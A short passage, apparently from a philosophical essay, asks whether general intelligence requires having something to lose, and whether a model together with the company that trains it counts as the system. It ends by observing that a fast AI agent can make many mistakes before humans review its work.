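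The answer also depends on what counts as the system. A company that trains a model, sells access to it, pays for its mistakes and retrains it can go bankrupt if the model is wrong too often. The company and the model together have a lot to lose, so step 4 is false of them. Someone who thinks general intelligence requires having something to lose could accept that the combination is generally intelligent and deny that the model is. But the combination learns slowly. An AI agent that does a week's work in an hour can make a week's worth of mistakes before anyone at the company checks its work.
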